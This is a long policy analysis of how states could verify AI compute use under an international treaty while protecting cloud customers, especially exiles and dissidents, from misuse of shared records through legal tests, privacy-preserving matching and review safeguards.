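Both sides have a point, because the defenders are mostly describing the treaty's text and the critics are predicting how governments will use it. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 already has similar powers and also covers cross-border evidence. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). It too allows states to refuse requests on grounds of political persecution, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* points out. The larger change is in which states can request evidence. Russia never signed the Budapest Convention, but it has signed the new one, as have China, Iran and North Korea, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

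By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention and three had ratified it, out of the 40 needed for it to take effect, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Canada signed in July 2026, but the United States has not. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, and all three rejected the clause that would let other members take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Members will also review each other's implementation, which Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* describes as another way to raise violations. But governments are still arguing over whether civil society groups at these meetings may refer to the situation in particular countries, and a review without such references would be a weak check.

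An additional protocol may also extend the UN Cybercrime Convention to more offences. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals, which governments are due to discuss in January 2027. Russia's draft includes extremism and the criminal use of AI. China wants to outlaw the intentional spread of false information using AI, and to make companies potentially liable for providing technical support to criminals if the companies should have known about the crime. That could easily include compute providers. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint.

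The safest arrangement for compute customers is for states to adopt common KYC rules without sharing data. The convention weakens even this arrangement, because any member could request the verified names in providers' files as evidence in a criminal case.

### Screening the government or the risk to the person

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the United States to make agreements under which a foreign government can send orders for data directly to American providers. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general, with the secretary of state's approval, must certify that the country's law gives robust protection to privacy and civil liberties. The factors considered include respect for the rule of law, fair trials, free expression, and bans on torture and arbitrary detention. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement.

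Each order must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person or account, be based on credible facts and be open to review by a judge or other independent authority. Foreign governments may not use the orders to infringe freedom of speech or to target Americans. The first two agreements, with Britain and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024.

This test covers how the government treats people, which the confidentiality assessments for tax data leave out. But the certification is a political decision that no court can review. The legal barrier that makes governments want an agreement also protects mainly the content of communications. Under the US Stored Communications Act, an American provider may already voluntarily give a foreign government a customer's name and address without any agreement.

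Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report to their own governments, which could then share selected information under mutually agreed criteria. They add that a global framework must accommodate China to be fully effective. However, criteria like those of the CLOUD Act would also shut China out.

Under Canada's rules, whether information can be shared depends instead on what the particular disclosure would do to someone. The rules grew out of the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria. American officials detained him at a New York airport in September 2002 and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured and held for about a year. A Canadian inquiry reported in 2006 that Canada's federal police had given the United States inaccurate information about him, without the usual restrictions on its use, and that American officials had very likely relied on it. The inquiry found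 no evidence that Arar had committed any offense. Canada apologized and paid him C$10.5 million.

Under a 2019 law and the directions that followed, Canadian agencies may not disclose information to a foreign body if this would create a substantial risk of torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, unless they can reduce the risk, for example through assurances. The directions cover the federal police and Canada's financial intelligence unit, and an independent agency reviews compliance every year.

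The wording protects any individual, so an official would have to consider an exile's relatives as well as the exile. It would not clearly stop a disclosure that led to a long but otherwise humane prison sentence, or to the loss of a passport. Officials can also rely on assurances from governments that have broken earlier ones. Still, the rule covers a danger that the CLOUD Act's screening of governments could miss. For example, Canada sent Arar's information to a close democratic ally that would have passed most tests of how governments behave.

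### Applying the tests to two schemes

The first scheme puts every cloud account in a pooled registry that all members can search. The second shares with other members only the names and usage totals of organizations that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP. No court has ruled on either scheme, so the conclusions below are inferences from the judgments and reports above.

| Test | Every cloud account | Organizations above 10^25 FLOP |
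|---|---|---|
| Legality | Could pass with a precise public law | Could pass, unless officials can lower the threshold at short notice |
| Legitimate aim | Passes for large users, but is hard to show for the rest | Passes: national security and public safety |
| Necessity | Fails | Probably passes for reports to the customer's own regulator; uncertain for sharing abroad |
| Proportionality | Fails | Probably passes for the organization's name; weaker for owners and log-in records |
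| Safeguards in the receiving state | Fails if any member lacks them | Passes only for members that have them |

The registry of all accounts fails mainly because nearly all its records would be useless for its purpose. The risk that developers split a large run among several accounts doesn't justify it. With a high threshold, providers can look for split runs without examining ordinary customers, and the law requires the less intrusive method. The log of network addresses makes the registry even harder to justify, because the High Commissioner considers laws that make internet companies keep all their users' traffic data neither necessary nor proportionate.

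Whether human rights law allows the narrow scheme depends on whether other states need the names. A national regulator can hardly supervise a company without knowing which company it is. A foreign government has a weaker claim, since it may only need to know that no unreported training run took place. If it can check this reliably without names, the necessity test rules out sharing them. If it can't, the severity of the danger would count in favor of sharing, and courts usually give governments wide latitude on national security. Even then, the reasons for sharing a name with Canada would not automatically justify sharing it with Russia.

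The covenant lets a state set aside Articles 17 and 19 in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only if it officially proclaims the emergency, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. Supporters of a halt to advanced AI might argue that the threat justifies using this power. But the power is meant for temporary crises, so it is poorly suited to a treaty like Scher and colleagues' draft, under which the halt could last for decades.

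### What protection companies have

The narrow scheme would pass more easily partly because companies have fewer rights than individuals. The covenant protects individuals, so a firm can't complain to the UN that another state has learned how many chips the firm rents. The GDPR and the cybercrime convention's rules on personal data also cover only individuals, but the convention's ban on using evidence in other cases without consent protects companies too.

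European human rights law goes further and gives companies some privacy protection. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for the home can cover a company's offices. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013) it accepted that tax officials could demand a copy of a company's server, because there were adequate safeguards and states have more latitude when a measure targets a company. A usage total reveals far less than a whole server, so a company would probably lose a challenge to a well-designed reporting rule.

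Commercial law may be more useful to the customer. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU if the access would conflict with EU or national law. This data could include a customer's usage totals. As under the GDPR, an international agreement can provide a basis for such access.

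In a 2020 case about tax information that Spain had requested from Luxembourg, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company ordered to supply information must be able to challenge the order before a judge, but that the taxpayer under investigation had no right to do so at that stage. If the same rule applied to compute, a provider could challenge an order for customer data, but the customer would have to rely on the provider to do so.

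Individuals' own rights apply once a report names them. Suppose an engineer who fled state A owns 30 percent of an AI company in state B. Sending A the company's total usage mainly raises a question about trade secrets. Adding the engineer's name makes Article 17 and the European rules on transfers relevant again. If the record is in Canada, it also raises the question of what A might do to the engineer's family.

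## Can compute use be checked without sharing names?

Whether other states need customers' names depends on what they want to find out. The partners in an AI treaty mostly need to know whether anyone has done a large training run that broke the rules. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), they must check two things to find this out: that a state's declared large-scale computing was what the state says it was, and that the state has no undeclared large-scale computing. "Large-scale" here means thousands of AI chips running for several months.

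A customer list can help catch a company that evades its own government, but it does little to show whether the government itself is complying with a treaty on AI development, because the government can control what goes on the list. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model could use its own data center or tell a provider to leave the customer off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat well-resourced states as the main threat to such a treaty.

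Names are more useful against private developers who operate in several countries, but even then most purposes need few names. The table below lists the least data each purpose needs.

| What the partner wants to know | Least data needed | Who needs names |
|---|---|---|
| Does the other state enforce its identity rules? | Numbers of customers checked and refused, plus an inspection of procedures | Nobody abroad |
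| How much large-scale computing happens there? | A total covering many customers | Nobody abroad |
| Did any training run exceed the limit? | A yes or no, with evidence from the chips or data centers | The home regulator |
| Did one developer split a run between two countries? | A match between two lists of large customers, and their combined usage | The two regulators, for matched customers only |
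| Whom should providers turn away after a violation? | The violator's name | Every regulator that must enforce the ban |

### Reporting only large organizations

A high threshold keeps small customers out of the reports, and Heim and colleagues want oversight to focus on the few customers who build the most advanced systems. A provider can keep a running total of chip-hours for each account and alert its compliance staff when an account reaches, say, half the reportable amount. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold is about 1.4 million H100-hours.

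The provider's report to its own regulator could then contain the organization's legal name, registration number and usage, but not its owners, contact details or network addresses. Foreign regulators could receive a code instead of the name, though the timing of a firm's launches can still reveal which firm the code stands for.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI computing and rates the use of billing records as deployable now. The main weakness of these records is that each provider sees only its own customers and none of the chips that companies own themselves.

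Providers can also try to recognize AI training from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified it with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Even without disguises, a 5 percent error rate is high when violations are rare. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs a month and only ten are large training runs, misjudging 5 percent of the others would produce about 500 false alarms, each giving an official a reason to ask for a name. Providers should therefore apply the size threshold first and use the classifier only on jobs above it.

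### Totals that give a customer away

Even a total that covers more than one customer can reveal how much one of them used. Suppose state B has two customers above the threshold. Firm X used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and B announces a total of 9 × 10^25. X subtracts its own usage and learns that its rival used 5 × 10^25. The rival's model probably has around 650 billion parameters, by the rule of thumb for training budgets. If a foreign government owns X, that government learns this too.

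A total can reveal one customer's usage even when it must cover a minimum number of customers. Suppose five customers used 60, 30, 1, 1 and 1 units, a total of 93. The second-largest customer can subtract its own 30 and learn that the largest used at most 63, which is within 5 percent of the true figure. Statistical offices therefore also withhold totals that one or two contributors dominate. They also have to check what someone could learn by comparing totals over time. If ten customers use a steady amount and an eleventh arrives in April, the difference between the March and April totals is roughly the new customer's usage.

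Another remedy is to add random noise to the total. Under a standard method called differential privacy, the typical size of the noise is

noise ≈ largest amount one customer could contribute ÷ ε

where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value protects more. If one customer might use 5 × 10^25 FLOP and ε is 1, the noise is also about 5 × 10^25. That would barely affect a national total of 10^28, but it would make B's total of 9 × 10^25 useless. The method suits countries with a great deal of computing, and a country with two large customers should simply not publish a total.

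Partial homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a compute scheme, this would stop the office that adds up the figures from seeing each customer's usage, but it would not stop X from subtracting figures from the total. The UK government's *Finance and Insurance*, part of a collection of case studies, describes a pilot of this method by the company Privitar. A public authority could learn statistics about a population from several private and public datasets without collecting identifiable information.

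### Yes/no answers and lists of dissidents

B can also keep its records at home and answer only yes/no questions about them, such as whether any customer exceeded 10^25 FLOP. B could back its answer with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. Such proofs are practical for adding up a few hundred usage figures, but Ansari cites earlier work that found them too inefficient for checking a whole training run. They also show only that B calculated correctly from the records it used, so a proof would still be valid if a provider had left out a customer.

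If state B also answers questions about named people, state A can check a list of 5,000 dissidents in 83 minutes at one name per second.

Repeated questions can also expose a laboratory's compute use. Suppose A knows that the laboratory used less than 10^26 FLOP and asks whether it used more than half of that. If A keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves it, so ten questions narrow the laboratory's usage to within about 10^23 FLOP.

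A limit of 20 questions a day would make the search for the 5,000 dissidents take 250 days. The limit has to apply to the whole state, because A could otherwise give 100 officials 20 questions each. But A could still ask about the 20 people it most wants to find on the first day, so the limit protects people low on the list much better than those at the top. A system that accepts only preset questions, none of them about a named person, would protect both groups.

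An audit log records who asked what, when and for which case. If each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, nobody can later delete an entry without being noticed. The log could show that A's AI regulator had been asking about journalists, but only if someone independent reads it, and by then A would already have received the answers.

Some privacy technology would make this abuse harder to notice. FCInet, a network that governments built for tax and financial-crime investigators, advertises a way to find information on a target without exposing the target's name to third parties. Investigators have good reason to want this, since a leak could warn a suspect. But if B can't see whom A is looking for, B's officials can't recognize an exile's name and refuse to answer. As a compromise, A could deposit an encrypted copy of each query that an auditor could open later, but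 B still couldn't stop the search in time.

### Why hashing a passport number does not hide it

Two regulators who suspect that a developer has split a run between their countries need to compare their customer lists. They might try to do this by exchanging hashes instead of names. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, so matching hashes reveal a shared customer. Nobody can calculate the input from its hash.

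If there are few possible inputs, an attacker can hash all of them without having to reverse any hashes. A nine-digit passport number has only 10^9 possible values. A modern gaming graphics card can compute more than 10^10 hashes a second with SHA-256, a common hash function, so it can try every passport number in less than a tenth of a second. The attacker then looks for each hash from B's list among the results to find the matching passport number.

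Common fixes don't help much. Adding the same extra text to every number before hashing doesn't stop an attacker who knows the text, and both regulators must know it for their hashes to match. A hash function designed to take a tenth of a second per number would raise the processor time needed to 10^8 seconds, but 1,000 processor cores could finish that in 28 hours.

State A issued its citizens' passports, so it already knows their numbers. It could hash the numbers of its 5,000 dissidents and compare them with B's list almost instantly, without trying every possible number. Hashed names are just as vulnerable as hashed passport numbers.

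Keyed matching prevents this by adding a long secret number, the key, to the calculation. Without the key, A can't produce hashes to compare. If both states hold the key, each can still test guesses, so an independent office could hold it instead and hash entries for both states. That office could also count the requests and cut off a state that submits too many.

### Finding shared customers without showing the rest

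Private set intersection removes the need for that office. It lets two parties find the entries that their lists share while hiding all the others. One version works as follows for regulators in states B and C:

1. Both convert each customer's company registration number into a large number, h, by an agreed public method.
2. B's regulator raises each h to a secret power b, and C's regulator raises each of its own to a secret power c. They use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the power from the result.
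3. They exchange the results, and each raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power.
4. They compare the final lists. The order of the powers makes no difference, since (h^b)^c = (h^c)^b, so a shared customer produces the same number on both lists. The other entries look random.

B can't test guesses on its own computers because checking each guess requires C's secret power. C can therefore limit how many entries B submits. In a variant of the method, the regulators learn only the combined usage of the customers they share. If a developer used 6 × 10^24 FLOP in each country, the regulators would see that the total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds a threshold of 10^25.

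The mathematics doesn't prevent B from adding names that aren't on its customer list. If B were an authoritarian state, it could enter the names of 5,000 dissidents and see which ones matched. C could require a provider to sign each entry to confirm that it is a real customer, but a government that controls its providers can make them sign false entries. C protects people more reliably by limiting its own list to organizations whose compute use is above, say, a tenth of the threshold. An exile newspaper would use too little compute to be on that list, so B couldn't find it there whatever names it entered.

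The software is fairly mature. *FinTracer and Friends* (2023), a blog post by a former member of Australia's financial intelligence unit, says that several commercial-grade products can match records across financial institutions. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the field, still describes such methods as a "promising opportunity" for regulators and the financial industry. No government seems to have used them for compute customers.

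Messy data make matching difficult in practice. Exact matching would treat the four English spellings of Ales Bialiatski's surname as four people. Company registration numbers work better, which is another reason to match organizations rather than individuals.

### What European financial intelligence units have done

The closest working example is Ma3tch, which financial intelligence units (FIUs) in the European Union use to find out whether another country already has a record of a person. An FIU selects records such as names and dates of birth, and the software turns them into a "filter", a compressed list that hides the original entries. The FIU sends the filter to partners it chooses, which compare it with their own records and see only the hits. They can follow up on a hit with an ordinary request. The matching is deliberately imprecise, so a hit means only that the sender probably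 has a record of that person.

False matches give people some protection. Suppose a filter wrongly matches 1 percent of names, and a hostile office tests 5,000 dissidents, five of whom are on the list. It gets about 50 false matches and five true ones, so each match has a one-in-eleven chance of being right. A match is weak evidence against any one person, but the police now have only 55 names to investigate instead of 5,000. If the office later receives an updated filter with different random errors, testing the 55 again would remove nearly all the false matches.

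A more basic weakness is that the sender can't count or limit the searches. According to FCInet, which also uses Ma3tch, the receiving organization runs them by comparing the filter with its own local data. A partner learns only about people already in its records, but a government looking for a dissident can add that person to its records. *Ma3tch* (2013), the conference paper that introduced the technology, went too far in promising that organizations could combine practically any type of information without infringing privacy.

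Little is known about Ma3tch's results. The European Commission's *Assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019) reports that Ma3tch became part of FIU.net, the EU units' exchange network, in April 2014. By December 2017, 18 units used it, up from 15 that February. They had 126 filters in place by April 2018, up from 90 at the end of 2016. The Commission concluded that the units had not used the tool to its full potential, even after Europol, the EU's police agency, urged them to. It gave no figures for how many hits were correct or helped to solve a case.

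The Commission has kept investing in FIU.net. A new version, which still includes Ma3tch, went live in February 2025, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025). At that point the network connected the 27 EU countries, Norway and Europol, with Iceland and Liechtenstein due to join. Pseudonymous matching between states is therefore practical. But these states are mostly democracies with similar data protection rules, so the network is a poor test of what happens when a member uses the system to look for critics.

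The Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024 2025* (2026) says that a matching system for the group's secure network is under development. That system may be a harder test, because some members are in authoritarian states.

Police in Europe use a similar two-step method for DNA. Under the Prüm system, a country that finds a match does not at first learn who the person is. It can ask for personal details after scientists have confirmed the match. The UK government's *Prüm Business and Implementation Case* describes a pilot in which Britain sent nearly 2,500 DNA profiles to four countries and got 118 hits. The first step protects people well when the DNA comes from an unknown person at a crime scene. It would protect a dissident much less in a search by name, because the police supply the identity.

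### Chips that report how much they have computed

An inspector could use hardware, rather than a customer list, to check whether a large run took place. Part of an AI chip would count the chip's operations and sign the count with a secret key stored in the chip. The inspector would send a fresh random number for the chip to include in its signed report, so that a data center couldn't reuse an old report. The report would need the chip's serial number, the count and the dates, but not the name of whoever rented the chip.

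Secure on-chip counters are still far from ready and need more research. An H100 already has counters, but Ansari considers them weak evidence because they were built for debugging and low-level software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On that estimate, a treaty signed today could not rely on them until the early 2030s.

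A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it ran while keeping the data secret. A developer could use one to show that a training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing the model. Versions are already on sale, but researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's by measuring timing or disturbing the voltage. Ansari warns that the technology on AI chips such as the H100 can't yet cover a training run on hundreds or thousands of chips.

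Until then, data centers could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data center records what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified chip time is too short for a forbidden run. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million, so the operator would have to account for nearly 97 percent of the year's computing to rule out one such run. If ten data centers of this size could split a run between them, they would have to account for about 99.7 percent of their combined computing.

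One way to verify the record is to repeat parts of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust. This protects small customers' names, but it requires the developer's code and data, which puts large firms' secrets at risk. No such data centers exist yet.

A less intrusive method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could run a finished model for users but couldn't be used efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and watch the site, but would not need the customers' code. Better methods of training over slow connections could weaken this safeguard. Ansari reports that startups already train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

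Rival states would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss security processors that would sit beside AI chips and check what the chips do. To guard against hidden backdoors, two rival blocs could each build a processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less than a 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 100. This might deter a state from a large secret computing run, which needs many chips, but it would not stop someone from stealing a model, which may take only one compromised device.

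Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three use chips or devices attached to chips, and evaders will probably be able to get around these until research advances substantially. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work. They could start much sooner, but depend on information from and about people. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely heavily on inspections and these human sources, which put employees at risk more than customers.

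Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They want to limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties' approval before anyone uses a verification tool for enforcement. The approval requirement matters because if a chip needs a regulator's permission to keep working, the regulator could shut down a critic's computing by withholding it.

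### What still needs a name

Suppose one person controls three companies that rent chips in states B, C and D. Each company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. If the regulators use private set intersection to compare company registration numbers, they will find no match, because each company has a different number.

The regulators could instead compare the owners' passport numbers or the accounts that paid the bills, again without revealing entries that don't match. If the money passed through several banks, they might need something like FinTracer, an algorithm that *FinTracer and Friends* praises for tracing payments between institutions while preserving privacy. It was designed to detect financial crime, and nobody appears to have tried it on compute customers. Even this may fail if the real owner has paid three friends to pose as the owners, and investigators will then have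 to read contracts, question people and trace payments by name.

The investigation would need the names behind three companies, but not a registry of everyone who rents chips. Only states B, C and D would have to see the files. Other members could learn that the three states had found a violation and stopped it.

If the treaty banned violators from renting chips in any member state, members would have to share names more widely, because every provider would need to know whom to refuse. The list would be short, but a government could try to add an exile's company to it, much as some governments seek Interpol red notices against their critics. Members would therefore need to see evidence of a large training run before adding a name.

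## What rules could prevent misuse of shared records?

Even with good matching software, regulators will sometimes need a name, for example to find out who owns three companies that seem to have shared a training run. Someone then has to decide whether the name may leave the country. Sastry and colleagues want the law to limit which controls a regulator can use, what information it can request and whom it can regulate. They also suggest judicial review, inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports. But they have in mind a domestic regulator that already answers to courts, whereas an international scheme would have to create most of its checks from scratch.

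In the rest of this section, state A asks for a record and state B holds it.

### Checks before B sends anything

An agreement can make the right to request customers' names depend on a state's record. The UK government's *Fifth meeting minutes*, from a committee it shares with the EU, describe a mild version: the European Commission planned to start exchanging vehicle registration data with Britain in 2026, after an evaluation had found Britain ready. For a compute agreement, evaluators would also have to check whether a state pursues its critics abroad and whether its courts can restrain its police. Such a test keeps out the most likely abusers without requiring officials to recognize individual exiles. However, it causes resentment and may drive some members away. A state that fails can also ask an ally that passed to make requests for it. Assessors will come under pressure to pass important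 countries, so access should expire every two years unless a panel renews it. A state's allies would then have to win a vote to keep its access, instead of only having to prevent a vote to remove it.

To keep records to their stated purpose, the requesting state should need the supplying state's explicit consent before passing them on. This is stricter than the default for financial intelligence units, under which the requesting state may assume consent to pass information to any authority named in its request. The supplying state could mark each record with a handling code, such as "AI regulator only, to check this training run", which would stop an honest official from forwarding the file to another ministry. Requiring consent would also slow down legitimate cases, and it could shield people who misuse the records. Scher and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies have a similar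 "third party rule", which can keep shared information even from oversight bodies. The consent rule should therefore exempt courts, auditors and the agreement's own complaints body. A dishonest government can still get around the rule easily. Its security service could read the file, learn where an exile works, and then claim that an informer supplied the address.

The UN cybercrime convention permits B to refuse a political request but doesn't require it to. A compute agreement could make refusal mandatory when B has substantial grounds for believing that A wants to punish someone for their opinions, research, journalism, religion or ethnic origin. B's officials could then tell A that they had no choice, which would make refusing easier.

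The objection to letting a state withhold a customer's name is that a dissident can also carry out a dangerous training run. A 1970 convention on hijacking offers a solution by requiring a state that won't extradite a suspected hijacker to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Similarly, if state B withheld a name from state A, B would have to investigate the run itself, stop it if it broke the rules, and tell A the result without the name.

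B's refusals must also not reveal whether someone is a customer. If B answers "no such customer" when it finds nobody and "we refuse" when it finds an exile, A can infer from the refusal that the exile is a customer. A rule like the Egmont Group's, which requires members to justify every refusal, would make this worse. B should use the same wording in both cases, for example that it has found no reason to release a record. A can still omit its political motive from the request or try another treaty. The UN cybercrime convention, as published by the Cyber Policy Portal, obliges members to give each other "the widest measure of mutual legal assistance". A compute agreement should forbid members from using other treaties to get records withheld under the agreement.

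### What independent review has achieved

Officials in state B may care more about good relations with state A than about an exile. An independent reviewer who must approve each release has less reason to put those relations first. The best figures on this kind of review come from an agreement between the EU and the United States on bank data. Under the agreement, SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, gives the US Treasury large batches of these messages, which Treasury analysts search for signs of terrorist financing.

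The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. Europol checked 33 Treasury requests for batches of data, taking two days on average. Overseers then checked all 29,807 searches, most as they happened and the rest within one working day. The Treasury could not pass on any results until the overseers had finished. They queried 697 searches and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. SWIFT had appointed three full-time overseers and the Commission one, so each had about ten searches to check per working day. A compute scheme with a few hundred reportable customers would need much less work.

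These figures show that review can be fast, but they are weaker evidence that it catches abuse. The overseers blocked 0.4 percent of searches, which could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. The EU's review team examined 20 searches and found no breach, but if 1 percent of all searches had been improper, a random sample of 20 would have had an 82 percent chance of including none of them. Europol also benefits from the program it checks, since it receives almost half of the leads. The Treasury already had the bank data when the overseers reviewed a search. In a compute scheme, the reviewer should see A's request before the record leaves B.

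A two-day review would fit even within the five days that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives a state to explain suspicious activity. A might still try to skip the review by claiming that a dangerous run is under way. An emergency would justify suspending the job, but B can order the provider to do that without giving A the customer's name.

### Checks after the record has left

B should tell the customer what it sent, to whom and why, as soon as a warning can no longer help anyone hide a training run. US wiretap law similarly requires the judge to ensure that the people named in a wiretap order are notified within 90 days after the order ends, though the judge may postpone this for good cause. If a run has finished and the evidence is secure, B seldom has a reason to wait.

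Notice lets an exile move or warn relatives, and lets a firm protect its systems or contest a false accusation. It should go to every individual named in the file as well as the firm, because an engineer may be in more danger than the employer. However, notice will also lead some guilty customers to destroy evidence of other violations. Governments could also avoid giving notice by keeping an investigation nominally open, so a judge should have to approve each extension of the delay, and the total delay should be limited to perhaps a year.

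People who learn of a transfer need somewhere to complain. ECBA, the defense lawyers' association, criticizes Interpol's complaints commission for having no clear deadline for states to reply. A government can therefore keep a doubtful notice in force by answering slowly. A compute agreement could require deletion if A doesn't justify its request within 30 days. ECBA contrasts the commission with the UN Human Rights Committee, which sends each side's arguments to the other before it decides. Hearings like this need staff, and some states will refuse to reveal their evidence. The larger weakness is that A can certify that it has deleted a record but keep a copy. The complaints body could more easily enforce orders to B, such as to correct a false entry, stop further transfers or pay compensation.

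Published figures could reveal a pattern that no single complaint would. For each country, the agreement's staff should publish the number of requests, refusals, releases and delayed notices, and how many of the customers concerned had crossed the threshold. If A asked about 50 customers and none had crossed it, other members would want to know why. Counts in the bank-data reviews show that European authorities made 15 requests for searches in that agreement's first six months and 508 in the 36 months to November 2021, a rise from 2.5 to 14 a month. Anyone planning a new channel should expect its use to grow too.

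The US Treasury won't disclose how many bank messages it receives because detailed figures can warn the guilty. Publishing only annual totals would reduce this risk. Publication should also be automatic. Magri and colleagues criticize Interpol for naming some countries under its corrective measures, such as Russia and Syria, but not others, so that publicity depends on outside outrage. A government could still keep its figures low by asking questions informally, unless every contact about a customer counts as a request.

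Suspension should remove a state's right to receive names but not its duty to report large training runs. Deciding who can impose it is the hard part. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the executive council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding that it or an ally had broken the agreement.

In World Trade Organization disputes, members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them agree to reject it, so the losing country's allies can't block it. A compute agreement could likewise let a panel of judges suspend a state unless every member rejects the decision. But a powerful member could stop the panel from working by blocking appointments. The United States did this to the WTO's appeal body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. Letting judges serve until they are replaced would help. However, no voting rule can stop a suspended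 state from leaving the agreement or withholding its own customer data in retaliation.

### A request about 64 chips

Suppose state A closes a university department that studies a minority language. Some of its staff move to state B, where they rent 64 H100s for three weeks and train a language model on books that A has banned. They publish a paper that mentions the chips and the dates. A's AI regulator then tells B that someone has trained a model on 64 H100s without a license, and asks for the customer's name, owners, contact details and log-in addresses.

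On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, the group performed

64 chips × 504 hours × 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

With 64 H100s, a run passes 10^22 FLOP in 44 hours but needs six months to reach 10^24.

A more skillful government would make its request through an ally, state C, which has a good record. C tells B that a developer has split a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP into ten rentals of 64 chips, nine of them in C and one in B. It attaches forged bills for the nine and asks only for the name and registration number of the customer in B. The table shows how both requests proceed, assuming that C passes the name to A as soon as it arrives.

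| Safeguard | What officials have to go on | A's own request | C's disguised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by record | The panel's assessment of the asking state | Stops here if A has no right to names | Passes |
| Purpose limitation | The size of the alleged run and the threshold | Stops if the threshold is 10^24 FLOP; may pass if it is 10^22 | Passes, because the alleged total is above 10^24 |
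| Mandatory refusal | The customer's file and advice from B's asylum and foreign offices | Stops, because A closed the group's department | Probably passes, because C has no quarrel with the group |
| Independent review | The request, the file and B's reasons | Stops; a finished run doesn't explain the need for log-in addresses | Passes if the reviewer believes the bills |
| Delayed notice | The date of the release | Nothing to report | The group learns that C has its name, perhaps 90 days late |
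| Complaints body | Evidence from the group and from C | Nothing to delete | Orders C to delete the name, which A already has |
| Published figures | A year of requests | Adds one refusal to A's total | Adds one ordinary release to C's total |
| Suspension | Proof of misuse | Possible if A keeps making such requests | Possible if someone proves that C told A |

If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, an official can reject A's request by comparing the group's compute use with the threshold, without knowing anything about A's politics. The group's safety under a threshold of 10^22 depends on people who understand why it left. That should be easy to understand in this case because the file names a department in exile, but they could learn much less from a list of owners with common surnames.

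B can still stop C's request by investigating the alleged run before releasing the name. Ten clusters that train one model have to exchange results, so B's regulator could check whether the group's chips sent large amounts of data to C. It could also compare C's allegation with what the group told its provider. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large users declare the purpose of their projects. Such declarations are intrusive, but here they would help B clear the group and tell C only that no split run took place.

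An investigation like this might take an inspector several days, which is practical if requests are rare. It works less well when B can't check the accusation using evidence in its own country. If C had claimed that a sanctioned businessman secretly owned the group through a company in C, C would hold most of the evidence.

### Joining the agreement without seeing the names

Countries that already trust each other can agree on these safeguards most easily, but they don't have all the chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped advanced AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. An agreement that leaves out authoritarian states would therefore fail at its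 main task, but giving those states equal access to customer names could expose the people they persecute.

Proposals for AI institutions also differ on whether membership should be near-universal or limited to allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes its title from the near-universal nuclear agency and treaty, but it also discusses a partnership of US allies. An alliance could protect names better, but it would also feed the suspicion, reported by Ansari, that compute rules are a cover for "AI protectionism" and American dominance. Wide membership can also deter an important state from joining. The United States, for example, has stayed out of the UN cybercrime convention, though there is no proof that the other signatories deterred it. The State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, only that it was still reviewing the treaty.

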